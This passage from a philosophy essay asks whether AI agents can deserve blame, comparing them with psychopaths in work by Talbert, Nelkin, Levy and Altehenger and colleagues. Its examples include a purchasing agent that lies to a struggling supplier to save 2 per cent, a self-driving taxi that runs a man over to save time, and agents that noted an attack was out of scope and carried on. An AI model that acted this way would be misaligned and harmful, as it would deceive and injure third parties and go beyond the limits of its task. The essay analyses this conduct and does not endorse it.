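Changing the prompt is a harder case, because a prompt can inform an agent, remind it of something or tell it what to do. Suppose the researchers add "Consider everyone this order affects" to all their scenarios, and the injury now changes the AI's choice in 60 of 100 pairs. The AI probably already had the ability to respond to injuries but was not using it. We would think the same of a driver who overlooks a cyclist until her passenger mentions him. If the prompt instead said "Never choose an option that injures anyone", the AI might only be following an instruction.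 The researchers could then check whether it also avoids harms the instruction does not mention, such as ruining the supplier.

A prompt can also change which character the network presents. A prompt that produces an honest character shows that the agent was capable of honesty, if the agent is the network. But if the agent is the character, the prompt shows only that another character would have behaved better. It would be odd to blame a ruthless buyer for lying because the network could have presented an honest character instead.

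### Abilities that others would have to install

People also get much of their moral ability from others, such as parents and teachers, so an ability can belong to an agent even if someone else put it there. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines a neurosurgeon who, without a man's knowledge or consent, gives him a new structure of desires that responds strongly to reasons. The surgeon has acted badly, but Bratman thinks she may still have produced a responsible agent. If he is right, a developer could also produce one by training an AI to respond to moral reasons.

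The agent would have the ability only from then on. If Bratman's patient had insulted a nurse on his way to the operating theatre, we could not blame him on the grounds that the surgeon was about to give him the ability. Nor can we blame the purchasing agent just because training it has not had could give it the ability.

The case is less clear if the ability is already in the network but only more training would release it. Anthropic sharply reduced misconduct by training on a small set of examples about advising users, which may have created a new ability or made an existing one easier to use. But an agent has little opportunity to use an ability that it cannot reach by itself. Similarly, a woman cannot pay a debt today with savings held in a trust that only her trustee can open, even though the money is hers.

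An agent may lose its excuse if it brought about its own incapacity. Brink's example is a person who is competent on medication and, while competent, decides to stop taking it. Similarly, suppose a purchasing agent that keeps notes for later tasks writes "Ignore what suppliers say about their finances" because such remarks slow it down. If it could respond to moral reasons when it wrote the note, it could not later excuse itself by pointing out that it never considered the mill owner's finances.

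The agent might also have been able to work around its weakness, as the alcoholic does. A purchasing agent that knows it tends to lie when a supplier resists could pass such negotiations to a member of staff. Concern for the suppliers would not motivate it to do so, but the hotel chain's rule against deceit might, if the agent cared about following the chain's rules. We could then blame it for not asking for help, though perhaps only in the way we blame an employee who breaks a rule.

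### Unwilling or unable

An agent that never acts on moral reasons may still be able to act on them. A landlord who has not lowered a rent in thirty years may have understood every tenant's troubles and preferred the money, so his consistent record does not excuse him.

Stephen Morse argues that we cannot tell an irresistible urge from one that a person did not resist, and that even an addict can refuse a drug if someone holds a gun to his head. Kant similarly thought that a man who called his lust irresistible would resist it if there were a gallows outside the house. Brink replies with his example of an agoraphobe who can overcome her fear only under threat of death. He admits that it is hard to tell "can't" from "won't", but thinks it is no harder than telling whether someone could have known that an act was wrong.

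An ordinary fine is enough to deter the AI in the experiment, without the threat of the gallows, so it has the self-control that an addict may lack. An addict may badly want to stop and be unable to. The AI could easily choose the other option, but it does not treat the worker's injury as a reason to do so. A defender of Fischer and Ravizza might conclude that the AI was able to spare him. The reply is that it could have done so only if it had cared about the injury or had some other incentive, and that it may have been unable to care.

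To find out, the researchers could make both options cost the same. If the AI then reliably avoids the injury, it is rather like the landlord: it gives the worker some weight but will not pay 2 per cent more to protect him. If it still chooses the harmful option as often as it did before the sentence about the injury was added, the injury probably has no weight at all. They could also make the injury worse, or argue with the AI. Baxter thinks an ordinarily selfish person could be open to persuasion, whereas nothing would make the psychopath understand why other people's needs should concern him. But language models often agree with whatever a user tells them, so the researchers would need to check that the AI's later choices changed too, and that a bad argument did not work just as well.

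If the injury made no difference in any of these tests, that would be good evidence that the AI, in its current state, could not respond to it. Those who think blame requires moral competence should then excuse the AI. Their view has the awkward consequence of excusing an AI that did not care about the worker at all while allowing blame for one that cared slightly about him and injured him anyway to save 2 per cent.

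## Whether indifference to others counts as ill will

An agent may show contempt for someone by ignoring a moral reason, even if it could not have responded to that reason. Philosophers who base blame on quality of will therefore ask what the lie to the mill owner expressed. If it expressed contempt for her, she has something to resent, but if the purchasing agent merely had no regard for her, she may have no more reason to resent the lie than a storm that delays a ferry.

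### Judging that an injury does not matter

Suppose a driver sees your bicycle behind his van and reverses over it because he can't be bothered to move the bicycle. T. M. Scanlon would say that the driver has in effect judged that the damage was no reason to stop, and that you can object to this judgment as well as to the damage. Scanlon says the same of someone who cannot see why injuring you should count against an act. Such a person, in a passage Levy quotes, "still holds that this doesn't count against it".

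Talbert defended a similar argument in 2008. A psychopath can treat his desire for a beer as a reason to rob a shop, so he can also judge that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason not to. He need not put this judgment into words. We can attribute it to him if he knows that the robbery will hurt her and goes ahead anyway. He cannot judge that her moral standing is no reason to hold back, because he does not understand moral standing. But Talbert argues that his judgment about her pain is disrespectful enough to warrant resentment, even if only she has moral concepts, because she thinks that her pain matters morally and he has acted on the view that it does not matter at all.

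Philosophers often call views like these attributionism, because on these views we can blame an agent for whatever we can attribute to it as an expression of its judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, attributionists have also argued that blame is a form of moral protest. The shopkeeper could protest in this sense even if nobody could expect the robber to see that he had done wrong.

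We can't always infer what someone judges from what he does. The driver might have thought that your bicycle was a reason to stop, but given in to impatience. We can make the inference for the idealised psychopath only because philosophers stipulate that he gives other people's pain no weight.

Levy objects instead to Scanlon's description of wrongdoers as having ignored or flouted what they owe to others. As Gary Watson had already pointed out, nobody can ignore or flout a requirement he does not grasp. Levy imagines that plants can be harmed and that this is a moral reason not to tread on them, though we are unaware of that reason. We would then do a great deal of harm on every country walk, but we would not be flouting a requirement.

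The psychopath is not quite in this position, because he knows that his victims are in pain. A closer example is gardeners, who know that mowing damages grass and judge that the damage is no reason not to mow. If the damage turned out to matter morally, they would have made the kind of judgment Scanlon describes, yet it would be strange to accuse them of contempt for their lawns. Scanlon's defenders could reply that nobody has told gardeners why grass matters, while the psychopath has heard all his life why he should not hurt people. But that difference counts against him only if he could have understood what he heard.

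Scanlon also points out that reasons can change our attitudes but not our height. Levy replies that this does not help if a particular person's attitudes do not respond to reasons. When the steering wheel comes off your car, you cannot control the car, even though cars in general can be steered.

Levy accepts that such people are bad but denies that being bad makes them blameworthy. Phineas Gage, for example, may have been disagreeable after his accident without being to blame for it. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly thinks that psychopaths' actions clearly reflect their vices, and that the difficult question is whether psychopaths are accountable. Nelkin disagrees with both about the vices.

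### Psychlops and the friendly psychopath

Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to show that being able to make judgments about reasons is not enough for malice. It can judge that something's flavour is a reason to eat it, and that an act is worth doing if it leads to a tasty meal, but nothing else matters to it. If it eats you, we could say it judged that your death did not matter. Yet Watson thinks Psychlops is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious.

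Watson does not draw the same conclusion about human psychopaths, who are far more sophisticated and live among other people as relatives, colleagues and competitors. They can oppose what someone wants because she wants it, as a man might sabotage the sale of his sister's house just to thwart her. Some enjoy causing pain and, on reflection, approve of causing it. Watson therefore thinks they can be malicious and cruel, although he denies that they are accountable.

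Nelkin's reply, as Talbert sets it out, starts from the difference between lacking respect for someone and disrespecting her. A stranger who has never heard of your grandmother has no respect for her, but he has not insulted her. Similarly, Psychlops has no respect for the people it eats, but it doesn't hold them in contempt. The human psychopath is cleverer and more sociable than Psychlops, but he is equally unable to see other people's interests as reasons. Nelkin therefore doubts that the psychopath can show more ill will than Psychlops.

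Nelkin argues that even psychopaths who enjoy hurting people are not cruel. She imagines a man who likes seeing other people have a good time, much as he likes beer, cigarettes and car chases. He may particularly like being the one who makes them happy, but he does not see their interests as reasons in themselves. Nelkin thinks he is not kind, because a kind person acts for someone else's sake. Enjoying other people's pain likewise does not make someone cruel, she argues. Cruelty also requires a further judgment, such as "his moral standing is not a good enough reason to refrain", and psychopaths are unable to make judgments of that sort. Ferzan, writing in Jotwell, found this the most compelling of Nelkin's arguments.

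Talbert thinks Nelkin has made the friendly psychopath unattractive by giving him seedy habits. We could instead imagine someone who enjoys poetry, opera, and giving people pleasures that turn out to be good for them in the long run. He resembles the sympathetic people in Kant's *Groundwork* who delight in spreading joy. Kant thought their actions had no moral worth but were still amiable. When a stranger does us a good turn and says "it was my pleasure", we are usually grateful even if we believe him. So we might reasonably feel something like gratitude towards the friendly psychopath, and something like resentment towards the hostile one.

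The example of the stranger is less helpful than it looks, since we normally assume he enjoyed helping us partly because he wished us well. Suppose he is repairing your car at the roadside, and you learn that he would leave you there with the engine in pieces if he got bored. You would probably lose most of your gratitude.

But the symmetry between kindness and cruelty is doubtful too. You have to care about other people at least a little to be generous, but not caring seems to be enough to make you selfish. The linen salesman takes no pleasure in the guesthouse owner's loss, so we would naturally call him callous rather than cruel, and callousness looks like an absence of concern. Nelkin could reply that we call adults selfish only because we assume that they could have cared. A baby who wakes her parents at three in the morning has no concern for them, but she is not selfish.

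### What an unused ability adds

Talbert tests this assumption by comparing two people who knowingly injure someone to get what they want. Suppose they are two linen salesmen who tell the guesthouse owner the same lie. Both know what it will cost her, both want the commission, and neither stops to ask whether the lie is justified. One is morally competent and might, in other circumstances, have seen why her interests counted against the lie, while the other is a psychopath who could never have seen this. On Talbert's view, the owner can resent both, because they knew the same facts and acted for the same reason.

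Nelkin says that the competent person is capable of real indifference, which is possible only when someone is "aware of something and still does not care". Talbert replies that the competent salesman was not aware of the moral reasons either, only able to understand them. If contempt means rejecting a moral claim that one grasps, only people who grasp the claim at the time can show contempt. Nelkin's argument would therefore require actual moral understanding, and it would excuse many ordinary people who do wrong without thinking about it.

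An unused ability can still affect whether we blame someone. Suppose two night nurses fail to notice a patient's alarm, one because she is not paying attention and the other because she cannot hear sounds that high. We would blame only the first, but she was careless and did not show the patient contempt. The example supports the argument that it is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they cannot do. It does not show that an unused ability changes what an act expresses, which is what Nelkin needs.

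Talbert considers whether resentment is misplaced when we direct it at a psychopath. Emotions usually represent their objects in some way; fear, for example, represents something as dangerous, so it is misplaced when the thing is harmless. Resentment would likewise be misplaced toward a psychopath if it included the thought that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against the act. But Talbert thinks the thought might be simpler: that someone has intentionally and without justification treated me in a way I did not deserve. Even if the word "resentment" applies only to an emotion that includes the more complicated thought, a very similar emotion would still fit the psychopath.

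In *Being Amoral*, a review of a collection of essays on psychopathy, Kennett doubts that this is enough for moral blame. One of the contributors, John Deigh, argues that even a completely egocentric person can feel resentment, such as a fictional psychopath who is angry at being double-crossed. If resentment is that basic, it might be an appropriate response to someone who is not morally to blame. Talbert therefore faces a trade-off, because the less resentment presupposes about the wrongdoer, the more easily it fits a psychopath, but the less it shows about his blameworthiness. The simpler thought, that the victim did not deserve the treatment, has some moral content, but it leaves open whether the person who treated her that way had to understand this.

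### Levy's arguments from content

In 2014, Levy argued that even if blame depends on the attitudes an act expresses, psychopaths deserve much less blame than other people, because their acts have little moral content. An act's content depends on what the agent intends and on which facts the agent is aware of and considers relevant. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, he argued that an act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent is aware of them but disregards them, and the least when the agent does not register them at all.

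An ordinary robber knows that the shopkeeper's terror counts morally against the robbery, and he disregards it. A psychopath may also know that she is terrified and ignore it. But Levy argues that the psychopath does not ignore her terror *as a moral reason*, so his act has less moral content than the robber's. In this respect he is like the anthropologist who breaks a local taboo.

Levy also imagines a psychopath in a community that wrongly expects everyone to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath does not join in. He has broken what his neighbours regard as a serious moral rule, but we should not condemn him. Levy says that breaking a genuine moral rule is no different from the psychopath's point of view, because in both cases he sees only a rule that other people accept.

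This comparison does not quite work. Refusing to hunt a slave is not wrong, so there is nothing to excuse. It also hurts nobody, whereas a psychopath who assaults someone knows that he is hurting her. Scanlon and Talbert blame him for how he responds to that knowledge, and they can agree with Levy that breaking a rule is not enough for blame.

Levy also argues that many psychopaths cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. A person, on this account, sees herself as continuing through time and has plans and projects. Killing her cuts these off, and lesser harms can interfere with them. To intend this kind of harm, an agent has to understand what it is to be a person and why that is valuable. Levy thinks many psychopaths lack this understanding because they are bad at mental time travel, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine oneself in the future. Remembering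 how nervous you were on your first day at school takes mental time travel, but knowing the date of that day does not. Someone who lacks this ability could intend to cause distress, as one can to an animal, but could not intend to disrupt a life.

Even if this is right, it may not reduce blame much. A man who sets fire to a cat for fun deserves severe blame, even though the cat has no long-term plans to disrupt. Levy could say that we blame him because he understands the cat's suffering, which a psychopath does not. But then the psychopath's excuse would rest mostly on the argument about distress.

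The evidence for the impairment is also thin. Levy cites two studies in which psychopaths remembered emotional material less well than controls did. He concedes that emotion normally helps people remember, so the psychopaths may only have lacked this help. He adds that psychopaths tend to plan badly. One prisoner said he was going to be an architect, a pilot, a surgeon and a chef, though he was qualified for none of them. Perhaps he could not imagine his future in a way that would have made him prepare for it. But his claims could also reflect grandiosity, which is a trait on Hare's checklist, and people can picture a future vividly without doing anything to bring it about.

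Levy also cites a 2011 study by Petrican and Burris, which linked a feeling of being stuck in the present to poorer recall of one's own life and to callous, manipulative traits. The study relied partly on self-reports and, as Levy notes, did not examine psychopaths directly.

Interviews give some further support. Kennett describes a study by Jonathan Glover at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, in which psychopathic inmates gave incoherent accounts, especially on moral questions, and struggled to say what they would do in a dilemma. In other studies, psychopaths contradicted known facts about their lives without noticing. This incoherence could be a sign of a fragmented sense of self, but people in secure institutions often have other emotional problems, which might also make it hard to tell a coherent story.

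Some offenders talk as if their victims had no lives of their own. Levy quotes one who said the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", and another who thought the elderly women he conned and robbed had got their money's worth. Monique Wonderly quotes a rapist who boasted that his victims would get their names in the paper. These men may not have understood what they had taken from people, but their remarks don't prove it, because offenders who do understand also make excuses and cruel jokes.

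This is fair evidence that many psychopaths plan badly, but weak evidence that they cannot see other people as having plans. Fraud is hard to commit without seeing that the victim has plans. The linen salesman's lie works only because the guesthouse owner is thinking ahead about the sheets she will need. Levy accepts that psychopaths who succeed in business seem to have less trouble with mental time travel and may therefore deserve more blame. He thinks this matters little in practice, because other psychopaths commit more of the violence. But the successful ones are important to the comparison with the purchasing agent, which also plans competently and deceives.

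If personhood depends on mental time travel, some psychopaths might not fully be persons, a possibility Levy leaves open. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Psychopaths and Responsibility*, a summary of one of his talks, suggests that they might be autonomous enough to count as persons and still not be morally responsible, although people often assume that autonomy and responsibility go together.

### An AI that understands moral standing

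The purchasing agent is much less like Psychlops than a simple program would be. A script that sends every supplier the same request for a discount can do only one thing, whereas the agent replies to what the mill owner tells it and can reason about almost any subject. But her loss was a side effect of getting a lower price, so the complaint has to be that the agent disregarded her, not that it lied out of malice.

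Here the indifferent AI differs from the idealised psychopath, who cannot make the judgment about moral standing that Nelkin says would turn his conduct into cruelty. Nothing in the definition of an indifferent AI rules this judgment out. Whether the purchasing agent made the judgment depends on what it was thinking when it wrote to the mill owner. Suppose the auditor finds one of these notes in its chain of thought:

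- "She barely breaks even, so she will match the price to keep the order."
- "People would say she has a right to the truth, but that does not affect the price."
- "She has a right to the truth, but that is not a good enough reason to pay more."

A psychopath could have written the note about her barely breaking even, since it mentions her difficulties only to predict what she will do. Talbert could still blame the agent, provided it really makes judgments, because it knew how the lie would harm her and gave that harm no weight. On Nelkin's view, the note shows only a lack of respect.

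In its note about what people would say, the agent mentions the owner's right without accepting that she has one. An atheist who works on Sundays may know that his neighbours think God forbids it, but he is not defying God. Similarly, if the agent thinks of moral standing only as something that humans believe in, its lie does not reject the owner's standing in the way Nelkin requires.

In the remaining note, the agent accepts that she has the right, in wording close to Nelkin's. If the agent believed what it wrote, it understood the claim it was rejecting. But "not a good enough reason" suggests that her right had some weight, and that the agent might have told the truth if the lie had saved only 1 per cent. An AI not motivated at all by moral norms would have to think that she has a right to the truth but that this gives it no reason to be honest, and an agent that thinks this may not understand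 what a right is.

Externalists can avoid this difficulty. On their view, the agent could judge that her right was a conclusive reason not to lie, and still lie because this judgment did not motivate the agent. Nelkin describes a similar indifference, in which someone grasps moral facts but does not care to act on them. Internalists would deny that the agent's judgment was sincere, so a wholly indifferent AI could show contempt in Nelkin's sense only if internalism is false. An AI with weak scruples, which current models seem to resemble more closely, could show such contempt whether or not internalism is true.

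If Talbert is right about what Nelkin's argument requires, the agent must also have understood the owner's right when it lied. Its answer to the auditor shows at most that it was able to understand that right. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack noted at the time that the attack was out of scope, and carried on. But those notes were about what the task allowed, and disregarding the limits of a task is different from disregarding the people whose systems one breaks into.

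If Levy is right, the purchasing agent could still make Nelkin's judgment, but its lie might have less moral content. Levy thinks that someone who learns moral rules without properly appreciating distress commits a lesser wrong by breaking them. A language model learns about distress from text and may never have felt any. One could object that a male obstetrician knows about labour pain only from what women tell him, yet would do a serious wrong if he withheld pain relief out of laziness. But he has been in pain himself, and an AI may have no comparable experience.

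This argument matters less for the lie than it would for an assault, because the lie also took a decision away from the mill owner, and Levy's argument about persons applies to harms of this kind. The agent may also be incapable of mental time travel, since a fresh instance has no past of its own to relive. But that doesn't mean it has no idea what a person with plans is. A woman who can no longer relive her past or picture her own future after a brain injury could still know that her daughter is saving for university. If she spent the savings on herself, she would be knowingly wrecking her daughter's plans. The purchasing agent likewise relied on the mill owner's plans, since it expected her to give up money now to keep an order she could not afford to lose.

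Levy could answer that exploiting someone's plans does not require understanding why they matter. But the agent explained to the auditor why the plans matter, so this answer depends on whether the agent understood its own explanation. If it did, there is little reason to think its lie has less moral content than the same lie from a greedy human buyer. It would also follow that a developer who improved an AI's understanding of morality without making it care could be making it a better candidate for blame.

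Nelkin might still deny that the agent was accountable. Ferzan's review in Jotwell describes Nelkin's view of a slave owner who truly cannot grasp the moral demands his slaves make on him. Because he has a general capacity to appreciate moral demands, which the psychopath lacks, Nelkin thinks we can attribute his wrongs to him and blame him for his character. But she does not think he is accountable for them. An AI that understood the mill owner's right but could not be moved by it would have a similar defence. We could call it contemptuous and still think it unfair to hold it to a demand it could not meet. Talbert would reply that if the contempt is real, the mill owner needs no further grounds for resentment.

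## The argument that an AI's missing desires make it blameworthy

Scanlon and Talbert blame an agent for its judgments, and it is hard to tell whether the purchasing agent made any when it lied to the mill owner. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, avoid this difficulty by looking at desires instead. They argue that some AI systems, including ones that exist now or soon will, can be blameworthy because they lack certain desires.

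### Travis and Tesber

The argument starts from a principle in Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). It concerns intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake and not as a means to something else. An agent is blameworthy for an act if either of these explains why the act made sense to it:

- an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or
- the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

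The good desire can be for only part of what is right, such as telling the truth, relieving suffering or not killing people. But the agent has to think of its aim in the right way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire* explains this with Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a runaway slave, from slave-catchers. Huck deserves praise if he does it because he wants everybody to be treated with respect, but not if he merely wants never to turn in a friend, since he would then also shield a friend who was about to do something dreadful.

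An agent therefore needs a good desire to deserve praise, but it can deserve blame for indifference alone. This makes the principle easier to apply to AI, since few developers set out to build a system that wants to hurt people.

Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis is a human who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark, the passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so Travis runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal and has learned the same thing about traffic rules. In the same situation, it detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

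We would call Travis ruthless and selfish, and his indifference to moral considerations seems enough to make him blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is just as indifferent. Neither driver wants the man dead, and there is nothing wrong with wanting a profit, so the case against both depends on the desires they lack. By contrast, a combat drone whose only aim was to kill people, whoever they were, would desire something bad, and Altehenger and colleagues would say it showed ill will.

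One might object that Tesber is indifferent only in the way that a vending machine is indifferent to your thirst. The machine does not care about anything, so calling it "indifferent" is a figure of speech. People do sometimes attribute mental states to machines literally. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) reports a study by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew harm would occur, and not just figuratively. But that finding is about knowledge, and the participants could be wrong. Altehenger and colleagues therefore try to show that Tesber really does want some things.

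### Four theories of desire

On the functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as profitable, and not for the sake of anything else, so it seems to have an intrinsic desire for profit. A critic could object that Tesber's representations are not beliefs, perhaps because it cannot put them into words. Altehenger and colleagues answer that, by this standard, babies, most animals and people with severe aphasia would have no desires either.

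The teleological theory holds that a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals, such functions come from evolution or learning. Design can also give something a function, as with a corkscrew, so Tesber's designers could have given it a state whose function is to make it pursue profit.

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold a reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She steps forward with her left foot, he steps back with his right, and she smiles. Seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between her step and his response. On the reward theory, because his learning system responds to smiles in this way, Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Tesber would similarly desire profit if representing a profit triggered a signal that strengthened whatever had led to the profit.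 Many AI systems learn in roughly this way, by reinforcement learning.

The phenomenological theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues say only that we cannot rule out that an AI has feelings, since nobody knows which physical or functional properties produce them. That gives us no reason to think that Tesber feels anything.

Three of the four theories therefore support the argument, though not equally well. The reward theory may not hold even for human beings, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. All our desires may need the brain's dopamine system to affect what we do, but some, such as those based on judgments about what would be best, may come from elsewhere. Arpaly and Schroeder also say intrinsic desires are a natural kind made up of "states of the brain", so Tesber's learning mechanism might only resemble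 a desire, as a dolphin resembles a fish.

Another doubt applies to all four theories. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes states that are about something in themselves from states that are about something only because people interpret them that way. A number in Tesber's memory might stand for profit only because its engineers use it that way. Altehenger and colleagues mention John Searle's argument of this type but say only that it is controversial and that they find it unconvincing.

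The purchasing agent's desires are harder to identify than Tesber's. A language model's network usually stops changing once its developers release it, so a low-priced order may not produce any learning signal. The reward theory might then imply that the agent has no desires, even if its developers trained it with rewards. The functionalist theory more readily implies that the agent wants low prices, because the agent does whatever it expects to lower them. But it may seek low prices only because the hotel chain told it to, in which case its more basic desire might be to follow instructions. That desire would not explain the lie very well, since the chain had also told it not to deceive anyone.

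### How a missing desire can explain an act

Even if Tesber has some desires and lacks others, it is blameworthy only if a missing desire explains what it did. We can explain a bad harvest by saying that the rains did not come. It would be absurd to explain it by saying that aliens did not give every creature on Earth eternal life, although the crops would have survived if they had. Arpaly and Schroeder think this is because the rains could easily have come. Philosophers would say that it rained and the crops grew in some nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things might have gone without much else being different, but that there are no nearby worlds in which aliens hand out immortality.

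The missing desire explains the death in the lane only if there are nearby worlds in which Tesber has a strong enough desire to avoid killing people, and in those worlds it does not run the man over. Altehenger and colleagues think both conditions hold. If Tesber's design was flexible enough, its programmers could easily have installed the desire. Tesber might also have learned it in a different environment.

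They also use this test to excuse toddlers and animals from blame, though these lack moral desires too. A toddler's or a dog's biology prevents it from acquiring a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. So there are no nearby worlds in which it has that desire, and lacking the desire does not explain the harm it does.

The programmers' options do help to explain the death. We may likewise explain someone's fall from a balcony by the lack of a railing, especially if the builder could easily have fitted one, but this tells us nothing about the balcony's will. Altehenger and colleagues could reply that Tesber, unlike a balcony, has desires, and that these desires made sense of running the man over. This seems right, but toddlers also have desires that make sense of what they do. If the toddler is innocent and Tesber is not, the difference must lie in how easily each could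 have acquired the missing desire.

Suppose two taxis have the same goal and the same information, and each runs a man over. The first taxi's maker could have added a desire to avoid killing people with an afternoon's work. The second taxi's maker built the goal into a chip, and changing it would have taken years. On the nearby-worlds test, the missing desire may explain what the first taxi did but not what the second did, so only the first would be blameworthy. The ease of the change matters a great deal to whether we should blame the first maker, but it is hard to see why it should make one taxi blameworthy and not the other when both have exactly the same desires.

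Tesber might still need its designers to give it the desire to spare people for their own sake, even though learning seems more like something it could do for itself. In reinforcement learning, the designers usually decide what counts as a reward, and the system learns how to get it. If Tesber were rewarded only for profit, it might learn to stop for people because accidents are expensive, but that would not give it the desire to spare them for their own sake.

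The test does not fully protect children from blame either, because it applies only to missing desires. A two-year-old who bites his sister just to see her cry may have an intrinsic desire for something bad, and we could blame him for that without asking what else he might have wanted. Altehenger and colleagues also reply that blaming toddlers would not be so implausible in the weak sense of "blame" they have in mind. That reply covers the biting too, but it gives up the attempt to exempt toddlers from blame.

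### Psychopaths whose condition is fixed

Travis, the linen salesman, might be a psychopath. Altehenger and colleagues say that this would not matter, since Talbert, Watson and Shoemaker all think that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the sense at issue. But Travis may not be blameworthy under Altehenger and colleagues' own test. Suppose his genes have made it impossible for him ever to care about anyone. There may then be no nearby world in which he wants to spare the guesthouse owner, just as there is none in which a toddler has a sophisticated moral desire. In that case, his lack of a desire to spare the owner would not explain his lie, and he would escape blame.

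He might instead have become a psychopath because he fell down the stairs when he was three, which could easily not have happened. There would then be a nearby world in which he cared about the guesthouse owner, so he would be to blame for the lie. Baxter (2017) traces the deficiencies of "hardcore" psychopaths to events outside their control. It would be strange if we could blame these psychopaths when the events were bad luck but not when they were almost inevitable.

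The possibility of treatment raises the same problem. In a comment below his essay, Sinnott-Armstrong notes that Michael Caldwell has developed a successful treatment for some psychopaths. If such a treatment could have given the salesman some concern for others, whether he is blameworthy might depend on whether a local clinic had a place for him. As with the two taxis, that depends more on what other people could have done than on what he wants.

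Altehenger and colleagues could drop the requirement that the missing desire be a nearby possibility, and ask only whether the agent would have acted differently if it had wanted to avoid the harm and had otherwise been the same. The two taxis would then get the same verdict, and the salesman's verdict would not depend on what had caused his condition. Some toddlers would be blameworthy too, so the argument would have to rely on the second reply. Dropping the requirement seems the better option, but a kind of blame that fits a toddler differs noticeably from what we usually mean by culpability.

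### Measuring concern in an algorithm

Another approach is to ask how much an AI system cares about people, not how easily it could have cared more. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes it produces for them. They look for this concern in the decision-maker's utility function, which represents how good or bad it considers each result. How bad it considers different mistakes determines how sure it must be before it acts.

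Suppose a bank's algorithm decides whether to refuse a loan to someone whose probability of defaulting is *p*. Lending to someone who defaults has a cost *L*, and refusing someone who would have repaid has a cost *R*. The algorithm refuses when this has the lower expected cost:

(1 − *p*)*R* < *pL*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 9 for everyone, but *R* is 3 for people north of the river and 1 for people south of it. The algorithm will refuse northerners whose risk of default is above 25 per cent and southerners whose risk is above 10 per cent. A southerner with a 15 per cent risk could complain that the algorithm treats a mistaken refusal as only a third as bad when it happens to a southerner.

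We could test Tesber in a similar way by finding out how long a delay it would accept to avoid hitting someone. If it would not accept even a second, it gives the person no weight, however hard it would have been to redesign, so the two taxis would get the same score.

This would not rescue the argument as it stands, because Babic and Johnson King are interested in resentment and indignation, which are stronger forms of blame than the ones Altehenger and colleagues defend. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King also think that Arpaly and Schroeder's account does not apply to the kind of algorithm they discuss. A low number may also reflect somebody else's lack of concern. If a manager at the bank typed in the 1, the southerner has more reason to resent the manager than the algorithm.

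### Engineered desires

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä base an objection on the fact that designers choose what an AI wants. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they suppose that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible for what it did, because of how it came to have those values.

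They borrow an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean secretly has brainwashers replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of it on reflection. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

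Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase. But Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. If the agent cannot get rid of them, and did not arrange this itself, Mele says it is compelled to have them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this agent, because even a robot that learns from experience has to start with some goal, such as maximising a reward, and cannot give that goal up. They contrast such a robot with a soldier's son who grows up to be a mercenary, comes to feel uncomfortable about the killing and becomes a peace activist.

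People also start life with desires they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. This answer is less convincing because they accept Mele's view that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, which means evolution could also compel us to have desires we cannot give up. If a robot's built-in goal excuses everything that follows from it, they need to explain why our built-in desires do not excuse what we do because of them.

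Altehenger and colleagues reply that however an agent came to be ruthless, it is still ruthless. If Travis had a terrible childhood, or if evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would be no less ruthless. They think that calling him ruthless already implies that disapproval is fitting, and that the same is true of Tesber.

The example of Beth partly supports them. After the brainwashing, she really is industrious, and the dean could truthfully say so in a reference, but it would be odd to credit her for it. We can similarly call Tesber ruthless without blaming it, unless blaming it means only disapproving of its ruthlessness, which is roughly what Altehenger and colleagues mean.

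### What knowing the norms would add

Tesber detects a man in the lane, but nothing in the description implies that it knows killing him is wrong. It has learned to break traffic rules only when nobody is watching, but it could have learned this from fines. The indifferent AI, by contrast, accurately represents the norm it breaks. Some philosophers would consider this difference decisive. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral cognition. If so, Tesber is not a candidate for moral responsibility, but the purchasing agent might be.

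On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, moral knowledge seems to matter much less. Huck Finn believes Jim is somebody's property, and even wants people to respect that property. But neither the belief nor the desire counts against him when he protects Jim, because neither motivates him. If Huck's mistaken moral belief does not make him less praiseworthy, it is hard to see why a correct one would make Tesber more blameworthy.

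An AI must still know the facts to be blameworthy. If Tesber had mistaken the man for a bin bag, a desire to avoid killing people would not have made it stop, so the lack of that desire would not explain his death. Likewise, the purchasing agent is blameworthy only if it knew that its message to the mill owner was false.

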